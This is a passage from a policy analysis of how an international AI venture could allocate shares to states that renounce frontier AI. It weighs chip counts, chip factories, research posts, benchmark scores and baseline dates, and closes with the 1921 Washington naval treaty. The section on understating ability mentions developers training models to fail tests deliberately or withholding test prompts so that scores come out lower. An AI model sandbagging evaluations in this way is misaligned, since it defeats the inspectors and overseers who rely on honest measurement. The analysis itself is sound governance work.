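Counting chips by who uses them comes closest to measuring actual capability, but use is hard to give up lastingly. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on. If a state made its developers end their leases, the cloud companies could rent the same chips to someone else the next day. Counting chips by location is more practical because the host government controls the site and can admit inspectors, cut off the electricity and have the chips removed.

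However, a key based on location alone would be easy to evade. If China scrapped all 1.8 million H100-equivalents at home but kept renting 1 million abroad, its K would be zero and it would earn the maximum, even though it still had more than a third of its previous compute. Adding rented chips to both B and K would correct this, but China would then earn shares for ending leases on chips that remain in operation. It would be better to ban renouncing states from renting compute for frontier training and give them no credit for complying.

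Counting chips by location would also favor countries that host foreign companies' chips. The Emirati company G42 plans to build a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and operate it with several American companies. From the planned power supply, Epoch very roughly estimates that the campus's second phase could hold 20 million H100-equivalents, which matches ChinaTalk's figure for the whole world. If the United Arab Emirates could claim all of this, it would receive shares for capability that mostly belonged to American companies. The members could use location to decide which chips count, then divide the credit between the host and the owner's home state. They should also exclude hardware that is only planned, since announcing a campus is easy.

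### How much compute each state has

Abecassis and colleagues report that the United States controls about 75% of global AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They rely on Epoch's data on clusters, which Pilz and colleagues describe in detail. Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and other public sources and found about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. They estimate that these systems make up only 10–20% of the world's capacity but think the shares are broadly representative.

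The absolute numbers are much too low. Abecassis and colleagues give the United States 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, but Epoch estimates that OpenAI alone used more than that two months later. They give China 231,000, about an eighth of what ChinaTalk finds there. The shares would still be correct if the researchers had missed the same fraction of systems in every country, but Chinese owners publish less about theirs. The US Federal Reserve (2026) therefore treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. If the fraction of capacity the researchers found was half as large in China as elsewhere, China's true share would be about 26%.

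A newer estimate suggests the opposite. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate where chips have ended up since 2022. It puts the United States' share at 72% and China's at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. ChinaTalk's count supports this, with 1.8 million out of 20 million, or 9%, for China. Adding the compute that Chinese companies can use abroad raises China's share to 14%, and ChinaTalk's 90% confidence range for that total is 1.8 to 4.8 million, or 9% to 24%.

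Customs records have gaps too. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, whereas Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch thinks the difference is consistent with smuggling. Estimates based on sales also slightly overstate installed computing power, because a chip may not be installed until weeks or months after delivery.

The United States is clearly far ahead on every measure, but China's position is uncertain enough to change the shares. Suppose that China and the European Union gave up all their compute, the United States gave up none, and the reserved pool was 20% of the venture. If China had 15% of world compute and the EU had 5%, China would receive 15% of the venture and the EU 5%. If China had only 10%, it would receive 13.3% and the EU 6.7%. An error of this size might be worth billions of dollars, so neither side could accept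 shares based on public estimates, and they would need a count instead.

### Old chips

Most estimates add up all the chips sold over several years. ChinaTalk, for example, does not subtract chips that have burned out. A renunciation key should count only working chips, and inspectors could estimate their number by running a test program on a random sample.

Working chips also lose value. By January 2026 the H100, which serves as the unit of measurement, accounted for less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue and the newer B300 for most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. An old chip performs as many operations as before, but its owner may soon replace it.

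If shares depend on current computing power, a state has a reason to surrender its oldest equipment first. By ChinaTalk's figures, 100,000 A100s, a chip from 2020, equal about 31,500 H100s in computing power, as do about 14,000 B200s. A state that owned both sets would earn equal shares for scrapping either, so it would scrap the A100s and keep the B200s. If the A100s had one useful year left and the B200s had five, scrapping the A100s would give up only a fifth as much future computing as scrapping the B200s.

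The members could correct for this by multiplying each chip's speed by its remaining life. They would have to agree on a lifetime for each chip model, much as tax authorities do for machinery. States with older stocks would object, but without the correction the venture would award shares for chips that were about to be scrapped.

### Chips for running models

Epoch estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and about half for inference, which means running models for users. A state may reasonably want to keep its inference chips, because its hospitals and companies depend on them.

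Inference chips are a large reserve of training capacity. According to Epoch, a laboratory with 1 million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. Half of OpenAI's compute in December 2025 was nearly 1 million H100-equivalents. If the agreement left inference chips out of K, a state could label most of its chips as inference chips, collect shares for them and resume training later.

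Counting every chip a state keeps is safer. The state would receive a smaller share because it would have given up less. An exception might be reasonable where inspectors can monitor what a chip is doing, a practice the draft treaty calls chip-use verification.

States could also exchange their hardware. If a state replaced its H100s with the same number of H20s, its K would fall by 85%, yet it could serve about as many users as before. The loss of training capacity would be real but incomplete, since a large enough cluster of H20s can still train models.

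### Checking declared stocks

The draft treaty sets out how inspectors could count the chips. It would cover every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to find these clusters, list the chips and move them to declared sites. An international agency would then check the lists, visit the sites and supervise transfers. It could ask for chain-of-custody records, which show who held a chip at each stage. It could also tell states to use fewer sites if there were too many to monitor.

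Small clusters would remain outside this system. Ten thousand offices with 15 H100s each would hold 150,000 H100-equivalents, three quarters as many as Colossus. The draft forbids states from splitting up or rotating chips to avoid the rules, and it asks them to monitor sales. Scattered chips would also be awkward to use for a large training run, which requires them to exchange data constantly.

Larger hidden stocks are a more serious problem. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The 90% confidence range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling escapes detection.

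Inspectors could compare declarations with suppliers' records. In one case that Epoch cites, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove that the chips went to China, but inspectors could start their inquiries there. If every state declared its stock, the agency could run the same check worldwide by subtracting the declared total from the number of chips that manufacturers had sold. The main omission would be chips from unlicensed producers, though this is a limited problem for now. Epoch expects Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

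A renunciation key changes the usual incentives in arms control, where states mostly gain by understating what they have. A state that intends to surrender its chips gets a larger share if it declares them all, because each one raises B. It may even declare chips that do not exist or do not work. The incentive to hide chips arises when inspectors measure K. A state could therefore borrow chips from a neighbour for the first count and return them before the second. Recording serial numbers would prevent this, provided the state had to hand over or destroy the same chips it had declared.

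The United States would be reluctant to grant shares for smuggled chips, since their purchase violated its export controls. But if the chips earned no shares, China would have no financial reason to declare them. A compromise might be an amnesty, under which a state could admit to smuggled chips and surrender them without penalty but would receive no shares for them. That would probably bring in some of the chips, though fewer than granting full shares would.

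### How states make chips

The supply of new chips depends on a few factories. Manufacturers use lithography machines to project patterns of light onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. After many such steps, the wafer carries dozens of large AI chips. A node is a generation of this process, and later nodes fit more circuits into the same space. The draft treaty counts chips made at the 28-nanometre node or later as advanced, but the leading AI chips come from much later nodes.

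Advanced-node wafer capacity, the number of wafers that a country's factories can process each month, must be measured together with yield, the fraction of chips that work. A factory that processes 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 AI chips, produces 420,000 working chips at a yield of 70% but 240,000 at 40%. Inspectors can count wafers and machines, but manufacturers guard their yields closely, and a state could overstate its yield to claim more shares.

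A processor also needs fast memory and a package that connects the two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks all three because a shortage of any one can limit production. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output of AI compute could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, according to Epoch. The American think tank IFP attributes Chinese companies' inability to make AI chips at scale to export controls on manufacturing equipment.

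The ranking of states changes completely here. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, South Korean companies make most of the fast memory, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and other machines that chip factories need. Yet the United States and China together have about 82% of AI compute, according to Epoch's customs figures. Japan, once a leader in scientific supercomputers, now has a marginal share of AI clusters.

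Even among these four, the ranking depends on what is counted. If the metric is advanced wafers, Taiwan leads and the Netherlands scores almost nothing, because ASML sells its machines to factories elsewhere. If it is lithography machines built, the Netherlands leads and Taiwan scores nothing. There is no natural way to convert between wafers and machines. Each state could argue that production would eventually stop without it, and if the venture accepted all four arguments, it would award shares for the same lost chips four times.

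### Renouncing a factory

A state could close a factory, limit its output, hand it to the venture, or keep it open but stop making AI chips. Closing an advanced factory would also cut production of processors for phones and ordinary computers. Stopping only the AI chips would cause less disruption, but the factory could resume making them fairly quickly with the same machines. The Netherlands would renounce capability by having ASML stop selling or servicing its chipmaking machines. Factories abroad would then lose capacity over time, even though the Netherlands had closed none of its own.

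In each case, much of the lost capability belongs to someone else. Taiwan has no frontier AI programme comparable to the American ones, and if TSMC stopped making AI chips, American developers would lose their main source of them. Manufacturing capacity therefore fails the first test as a measure of a state's own frontier capability, even though it largely determines how much compute the world will have in a few years.

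A customer also cannot renounce manufacturing capacity by cancelling its orders. IFP points out that making chips for Chinese customers can use up capacity that would otherwise serve American ones. Likewise, if a renouncing state stopped buying, TSMC could sell the freed capacity to another country. World production would fall only if the factory's owner or its host government agreed to limit it.

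Factories do better on the remaining tests. They are large, few and hard to hide, and they take years to build, so a state could not easily add one just to earn shares. It could more easily inflate its score by reclassifying lines that make ordinary processors as AI capacity. Inspectors could guard against this by counting only the AI chips that a factory had delivered.

### Paying once for a factory and its chips

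A key that counted both compute and manufacture could easily pay twice, because a factory's value lies in the chips it will make.

Suppose a factory in State T would make 100,000 more chips, all of which State U has ordered. T closes the factory and receives credit for 100,000 chips. U claims that its baseline should include the chips on order, gives up its programme and receives credit for the same 100,000. Other states scrap 200,000 existing chips. If the pool is 20% of the venture, counting the unmade chips twice cuts the other states' share of the venture from 13.3% to 10% and raises the combined share of T and U from 6.7% to 10%.

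The members could avoid this by counting existing chips where they are located and future chips only at the factory. U would then earn nothing for its orders. The members would still have to forecast how many chips the factory would have made and for how long, and T would have an incentive to forecast a high number.

Leaving factories out of the pool would be simpler. The key would count working chips in declared data centres, and the venture would pay factory owners separately for lost sales, under contracts like those between any large buyer and its suppliers. Taiwan and the Netherlands would receive money for limiting production without having to claim that they had given up their own frontier AI programmes. If the venture bought most of its chips from TSMC, it could make the production limit a condition of its orders.

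## Measuring researchers and model performance

Chips alone do not determine how good a state's models are, so the founders might also count researchers, or ignore both and test the finished models.

### Where researchers trained and where they work

Most international counts of AI talent are based on researchers who published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes a 2019 sample of 675 authors whose universities and employers were recorded by the Paulson Institute. The sample does not include nationality, so Carnegie uses the country of a person's first degree as a rough proxy.

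In 2019, 29% of top researchers had taken their first degree in China, but only 11% worked there. For the United States, the figures were 20% and 59%. If these two countries divided a pool of shares by number of top researchers, China would receive 59% counting researchers by where they took their first degree, and 16% counting them by where they worked.

China's position has since strengthened. By 2025, half of the researchers at NeurIPS had earned their first degree in China and 12% in the United States. Nine of the ten universities that trained the most authors were Chinese, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, and the share of Chinese-trained researchers who stayed in the country had more than doubled since 2019.

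The result also depends on which authors one counts. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, reproduces a ranking from The Economist that assigns each paper to the country where its first author works. A paper with a first author in Paris and five co-authors in Beijing counts for France. KrASIA cites data on authors' institutions that put Tsinghua University in Beijing first in 2025 and Google second, followed by two more Chinese institutions.

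These counts are a poor measure of frontier work. A doctoral student with one paper counts as much as someone who has led the training of a frontier model, and City AM notes that nearly half of China's researchers are still in education. Citations are no better, because they arrive late. Johnston and Zegart, in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, found that the median citation count of DeepSeek's researchers rose from 249 to 681, partly because other scientists took up the work the company published in 2025. An allocation key based on citations would have undervalued the team until after it had succeeded.

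Place of work still seems the best basis for counting researchers, because the state where a researcher works can stop their project. In 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA. If researchers were counted by nationality or training, China would claim shares for people whose work it cannot stop.

### What a state can renounce

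A state can ship its chips to the venture, but its researchers would have to agree to go and could resign after they arrived. Governments have limited influence over where such people settle. Of the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had first degrees from China and jobs in the United States, 87 were still at American institutions when Carnegie followed up, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Johnston and Zegart, by contrast, found that 70.3% of DeepSeek's internationally mobile contributors had ended up in China. The samples probably explain much of the difference, since Carnegie started with people already working in the United States and Johnston and Zegart with contributors to a Chinese company's research.

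A state cannot make researchers forget what they know either, but it can stop employing them on frontier projects, or stop funding that work.

Suppose a state employs 1,000 people on frontier projects and closes 800 of those posts, so its R is 800. If 500 of those people then join frontier projects in a country outside the agreement, frontier projects worldwide have lost only 300 people, but the state still receives shares for 800. The state could also inflate its baseline by moving a university's computer science department onto the payroll of a frontier project. Inspectors could compare the state's declared list of staff with tax records and interview a sample of them, but they would still have to decide who counts as a frontier researcher.

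Research posts are a better unit than funding. Funding is easier to read from a budget, but it is easier to inflate because a state could double its claim by doubling salaries. If the budget included chips, the venture would credit the state for them twice.

### How an index combines many tests

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for AI models, such as maths or programming problems. Models improve so quickly that the best ones soon score close to 100% on any given benchmark, which can then no longer be used to tell them apart. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks of different difficulty to avoid this problem.

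Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. If C equals D, the model scores 50%.

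The estimated C is 1.81 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 and 2.65 for OpenAI's GPT-5. On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 1.81 and α = 2, Claude would score 50% and GPT-5 would score σ(2 × (2.65 − 1.81)), or 84%.

Ho and colleagues estimated C, D and α from benchmark scores by finding the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The models need not all have been tested on the same benchmarks. If one benchmark has scores for a first and second model, and another has scores for the second and a third, the fit can place all three on one scale.

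A single score necessarily leaves out some differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that includes images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Two states with equal scores could therefore give up quite different abilities.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

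Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

Several organisations compared the two countries' models in 2026, each on its own scale. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the November scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives those from the LiveBench benchmark. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, ran its own evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch's index has no official score for Kimi K3, which was the Chinese company Moonshot's leading model in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analysis by the commentator scaling01 (2026), estimates one using Epoch's method. The last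 column of the table shows the share China would get if each country gave up its whole score and the key divided the pool in proportion to the scores.

| Scale | Date | American model | Chinese model | Gap in points | China's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis | November 2026 | 65 | 47 | 18 | 42% |
| LiveBench | October 2026 | 83.4 | 81.1 | 2.3 | 49% |
| Epoch's index, estimated | July 2026 | 160 | 155.5 | 4.5 | 49% |
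| CAISI | April 2026 | 1,260 | 800 | 460 | 39% |

Some of the variation comes from the dates and models, but the scales also differ. The "3%" in Mint's headline is 2.3 points divided by 83.4, which does not measure how hard those points are to gain.

The estimates in months are closer together. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April, and scaling01 put Kimi K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind in July. In the newest estimate, which Tom's Hardware attributes to Epoch, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware says the gap could grow to nine months as access to chips and American models tightens.

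Rankings change even faster. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September on Artificial Analysis's list, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). China had lost no capability, but other companies had released better models.

### Why points need a true zero

Allocating shares in proportion to a measure of capability makes sense only if zero on that measure means no capability. A count of chips meets this condition, since a state with no chips has no computing power and 200 chips of one model are twice as many as 100. By contrast, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because zero degrees Celsius does not mean no heat.

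Epoch's index, like the Celsius scale, has a zero set by convention. Only the difference between C and D affects the score in the formula, so adding the same number to every C and every D changes no predictions. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of an old benchmark called WinoGrande. For the published index, Epoch AI stretched and shifted the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch calls the scale arbitrary and absolute values "meaningless by themselves", and it may revisit these two anchors.

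The division of the pool depends on where the capability scale starts, and the data give no basis for choosing one starting point over another. Suppose State X scores 167 and State Y scores 160, and both give up frontier AI altogether. If the key counts from Epoch's zero, X receives 167 ÷ 327 = 51% of the pool and Y receives 49%. If it counts only points above 150, X has 17 and Y has 10, which gives them 63% and 37%. If it counts from WinoGrande's difficulty, which is roughly 87 on the published scale, they receive 52% and 48%.

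The renunciation key subtracts K from B, which removes the problem if both states keep a model that has a score. With a common cap of 150, R is 17 for X and 10 for Y, wherever the zero lies. But the shares then depend heavily on the cap. Raising it to 155 would give X 71% and Y 29%, although both would give up less. X would therefore push for a high cap, the opposite of what the founders want.

### Months, task lengths and compute

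The founders could express the same gap in months. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so State Y's 7-point gap is a lag of six months. Lag has a natural zero at the frontier, but the leader would then score zero and receive nothing. To reward the leader, the key would have to count each state's months ahead of some older model. Measured from GPT-5, X is 14.6 months ahead and Y is 8.6, which again gives 63% and 37%. The shares are the same because dividing points by a constant rate changes only the unit, so the founders would still have to choose a zero.

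The rate also varies. Since January 2026, the best models with openly released weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take almost seven months. The lag also depends on whether it is measured backward or forward. scaling01 estimates that American models reached Kimi K3's level of performance about five months earlier, but expects Chinese models to take about 11 months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a stronger model released in April.

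The length of task that a model can complete does have a true zero. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how long skilled people need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. When Epoch launched its index, it found that 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of this time. At that rate, a 7-point lead means tasks 2.6 times as long, so X would receive 73% of the pool.

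CAISI's scores allow a similar calculation with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Its method assumes that a model's odds on a task depend only on the model's score minus the task's difficulty, so the ratio between two models' odds is the same for every task. By CAISI's conversion, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has more than 12 times the odds of DeepSeek V4 Pro. A key based on odds would give the United States about 93% and China 7%, wherever the scale's zero is set. This split looks extreme for two models that both scored 96% on one of CAISI's maths tests.

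The compute needed to match a model also has a true zero. To use it, the members would have to agree on how performance rises with compute. If every tenfold increase in compute added 10 points, matching X would take five times as much compute as matching Y, and X would get 83%. If a tenfold increase added 20 points, X would get 69%.

| Method | State X | State Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Index points, from Epoch's zero | 51% | 49% |
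| Index points above 150 | 63% | 37% |
| Months ahead of GPT-5 | 63% | 37% |
| Length of tasks | 73% | 27% |
| Compute, if tenfold adds 20 points | 69% | 31% |
| Compute, if tenfold adds 10 points | 83% | 17% |

Real models do not follow any single rate. GPT-4 scores about 126 on Epoch's index. Two years later, the Chinese company Alibaba trained a version of its Qwen3 model that scores 145, using less than a quarter as much compute by Epoch's estimates. xAI's Grok 4 scores only 2 points more than that version of Qwen3 but took about 100 times as much compute, though Epoch calls its estimate of Grok's compute speculative. The compute needed to match a model therefore depends on whose methods one assumes. The members would do better to count chips directly if they have to negotiate that as well.

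### Training on the test and copying a rival

A developer can raise a model's score without making it much more capable, for example by training it on a benchmark's published questions or close imitations of them. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which includes unpublished tests in its evaluations, found it closer to GPT-5, then eight months old. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%.

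This does not prove that DeepSeek trained on the public tests. For instance, the maths test on which both models scored 96% is too easy to show any difference between them. But Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others do. If so, its index understates how far those models are behind the frontier. Unpublished tests help, but China would be very unlikely to let a US government agency write the tests that determine its shares.

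Developers can also gain points through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale, according to The Korea Times. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress comes from distillation.

If the accusation is right, some of the capability in China's score depends on access to American models. If shares were based on scores, the venture would give the United States shares for the original model and China shares for the copy. China's developers might also fall behind once American companies stopped releasing new models, even if China had given up nothing. Copying a model's outputs distorts compute and staff counts less, because it adds neither chips nor researchers.

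### Understating and overstating ability

As with chips, a state gains from a high B and a low K. A developer can lower a model's score by training it to fail deliberately or testing it under poor conditions. Even small changes can be enough. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), maths scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had written for such tests. Nobody hid the prompt in that case, but a state that wanted a low K could withhold one like it.

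A state could also keep its best model out of the test. A finished model is easier to hide than a data centre because it is a file that fits on a few disks. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its official launch.

A state could also surrender its best model and later rebuild it from an older one. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving the base model of GLM-5.2 much more post-training, the later stage that teaches a model particular skills. A state that deleted GLM-5.3 and kept GLM-5.2 could repeat that post-training without training a new base model.

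Even honest scores are too imprecise for dividing ownership. scaling01's estimate for Kimi K3 has a 90% confidence range of 153.9 to 158.2. If the American score were 160 and shares were proportional to points above 150, China's share could be anywhere from 28% to 45%. Epoch also refits its whole index as new results arrive, so a state's score can shift slightly even if its models don't change.

### Weights that anyone can download

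Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights on 27 July so that companies and governments could run the model on their own systems, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Once a developer releases a model's weights, no government can recall the copies. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and tested it on its own servers, so an American agency has had a copy that China cannot delete.

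A state should earn no shares for destroying its own copy of a released model, since it could download the model again and so would give up nothing. Otherwise a state could publish its weights, delete its copy and claim to have renounced the capability, while every other country could now use it.

Any state can run open-weight models, so the best of them also sets a floor on every state's capability. If that model scored 159, State X's 167 would be only 8 points above the floor, and State Y's 160 would be 1 point above it. If shares were proportional to these margins, X would get 89% of the pool. Y could lose almost its entire claim because a company in a third country had published a model.

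Having a model's weights also shows little about who could build the next model. A hospital can run GLM-5.2 with a few rented servers and no AI researchers. Z.ai, which made it, has the staff, data and methods to train a successor, and kept all of them when it released the weights. Many companies can fine-tune an open model, but that takes far fewer resources than training a new one. If the key were based on the best model running in each country, almost every state could claim nearly as much capability as China.

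### Posts as a metric, scores as a check

Research positions could serve as a metric alongside compute. They have a true zero, and a state can add them up across its companies and eliminate them. They predict capability less well than chips do, and the state can inflate them more easily, so they should probably have only a small influence on the shares. Model scores should not affect the shares, because their zero is arbitrary and a state cannot reliably surrender the capability behind them.

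Scores can still help inspectors check a state's declared chips and staff. Suppose a state reports that it has kept 10,000 H100-equivalents and 50 frontier researchers, and one of its companies then releases a model that matches the frontier on unpublished tests. The state may have hidden chips, but the company may also have distilled a rival's model or improved an open one. Inspectors could ask for the training records and compare the electricity used at the declared sites with the compute such a model would need. They could learn much less from a poor score, because the state might have withheld its best model.

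## Choosing the baseline

If the key counts working chips and perhaps research posts, the members still have to decide which ones to include in a state's baseline. They could count what each state holds on a fixed date, average its holdings over past years, or add projects under construction. They could also forecast what each state would have built without an agreement, or ignore its holdings and apply a common benchmark to every state.

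### Two states under five baselines

Suppose State A has 100 units of computing power and doubles it every year, while State B has 20 and quadruples it. A year later, when they hold 200 and 80, they agree to give it all up, so K is zero and each state's R equals its baseline. By then both are halfway through installing the hardware that would take them to 400 and 320 the following year. The forecast in the table assumes they would have kept growing at these rates for two more years.

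| Baseline | State A | State B | A's share of the pool | States it favours | Data it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holdings on a fixed date | 200 | 80 | 71% | Those that built early | One inspection |
| Average of the two yearly counts | 150 | 50 | 75% | Slow growers and those that have cut back | Past records |
| Holdings plus construction, by degree of completion | 300 | 200 | 60% | Those building fast | Site visits and contracts |
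| Forecast for two years later | 800 | 1,280 | 38% | The fastest growers | Assumptions about money, electricity and chip supply |
| Common benchmark of 100 units | 100 | 100 | 50% | Those with little or nothing | Agreement on the benchmark |

A fixed date suits shares that compensate for lost income and investment, because a state that gives up working chips loses something it has paid for. It also requires the least work from inspectors.

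An average is harder to inflate at the last minute, since chips that a state installs two months before the end of a two-year period add only a twelfth of their number to the average. But calculating an average requires records that may not exist. In the data of Pilz and colleagues, China's share of the world's AI computing power rises from about 20% at the start of 2019 to 40% at the start of 2022, then falls to 15% by March 2025. They cannot tell whether the peak was real or came from gaps in their data, so an average that included 2022 could award China shares for computing power it never had.

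The common benchmark needs the least information about chips. It could be the same for every state, as in the table, or rise with population or economic output. But it has little to do with what a state gives up. If State A kept 110 of its 200 units, it would have given up 90, yet its R would be 100 − 110 = −10. The members would have to treat this as zero, while a state that had never owned a chip would earn the maximum.

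### How fast the shares change

If the members count holdings on a fixed date, A's share depends heavily on the date chosen. It falls from 83% at the first count to 71% after one year, 56% after two and 38% after three, although A has four times as much computing power by the two-year point. A therefore wants an early date, while B gains from each month of delay. If the pool were 20% of a venture worth $1,000 billion, a delay of three months after the first count would cost A 2.5% of the pool, or about $5 billion.

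These growth rates are invented but close to real ones. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing power of the leading AI clusters grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's total AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

Fast growth changes the shares only if states grow at different rates, and the evidence on those differences is poor. If China's 40% share in 2022 was real, computing power in the rest of the world has since had an annual growth factor about 1.5 times China's. In the example, the faster state's growth factor is twice the slower one's, which is not much more extreme.

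Growth rates also differ within countries. According to Pilz and colleagues, the leading company clusters grew 2.7-fold a year and the leading public ones 1.9-fold. Over three years at those rates, a state that relied on government and university supercomputers would have lost about two thirds of its position relative to a state with large companies.

More recent estimates suggest China's share is still falling but could recover. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, a smaller share than before. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes China's share will rise from around 11% to around 15% by 2031. Its 11% also comes from Epoch's data on owners, but it measures gigawatts of electricity,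 and Chinese-owned chips probably do less computing per watt. If these figures are roughly right, China would do better with a baseline year of 2022 or 2031 than 2026, and the United States would prefer 2026.

### The battleship Mutsu

Naval powers faced a similar problem with battleships in November 1921, when Britain, Japan, France and Italy joined the United States at a conference in Washington to end a costly naval race. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) sets out the American plan. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the powers stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and scrap some of their older ones. The limits would reflect each navy's existing strength, which Hughes measured by capital ship tonnage.

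Hughes wanted existing strength to include unfinished ships, in proportion to how much of each had been built. On that basis, a 40,000-ton ship that was 70% complete would count as 28,000 tons. The United States offered to scrap 15 ships under construction, totalling 618,000 tons, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers. The Spectator's *The Washington Conference* noted that some of them were 60–80% complete. If the conference had counted only finished ships, the United States would have received no credit for any of the 15.

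The plan used existing strength to decide what each navy could keep, and no government received shares or money for the ships it scrapped. A renunciation key uses existing strength to decide what each state receives for giving up capability. In both cases, a state with a higher starting figure gets a better deal, so governments have the same reason to argue about that figure.

Hughes proposed limits of 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan (The Spectator, 1921), a ratio of 5:5:3. The three navies would scrap 66 ships in total. One was the Mutsu, a new Japanese battleship that Hughes had described as launched but not in service. Japanese newspapers objected that the navy had already commissioned her (Papers Past, *The Naval Ratio*). She had entered service a few weeks before the conference, and donations from schoolchildren had paid for much of her construction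 (Naval Gazing, 2018).

By 30 November the delegates had agreed on the ratio but were deadlocked over the Mutsu, according to the naval history site Navy General Board. Hughes's plan allowed each navy one recently completed ship: Hood for Britain, Maryland for the United States and Nagato for Japan. Keeping the Mutsu would give Japan two. Japan accepted the ratio unconditionally, but Admiral Kato pleaded to keep the ship, according to Papers Past's *Disarmament*, and in mid-December the Americans gave way.

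The other two navies received new ships in return. The United States could finish two battleships that were about 90% complete and would scrap two older ones, the North Dakota and the Delaware. According to Papers Past's *Smaller Navies*, Hughes explained that the difference in tonnage was small but the Mutsu would give Japan a second ship of the latest design. Britain had no battleships under construction, so it could build two of up to 35,000 tons each and would scrap four older ships when the new ones were ready.

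The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) gives the tonnage in the final text. The US total would rise from 500,650 to 525,850 tons. Britain's would fall from 580,450 to 558,950, though its fleet would be more modern. Japan still kept ten ships, as under Hughes's plan, so it must have given up an older one in place of the Mutsu. The long-term limits rose to 525,000 tons each for the US and Britain and 315,000 for Japan.

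The dispute over whether one ship was finished therefore ended with five modern battleships beyond those Hughes had proposed, counting the Mutsu, and with limits 5% higher for all three navies. The states kept their ratio by disarming less. A venture could settle such a dispute more easily because shares, unlike battleships, are divisible. If one state proved that a disputed data centre was in service, the members could recalculate the shares without anyone having to build another.

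The Mutsu might have caused less trouble if the governments had agreed beforehand what counted as finished and on which day. The treaty did set a date in its special rule for existing aircraft carriers, which covered those afloat or under construction on 12 November 1921, when the conference opened, rather than on 6 February 1922, when the governments signed. A state could therefore gain nothing under that rule by starting a carrier during the talks.

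### Data centres under construction

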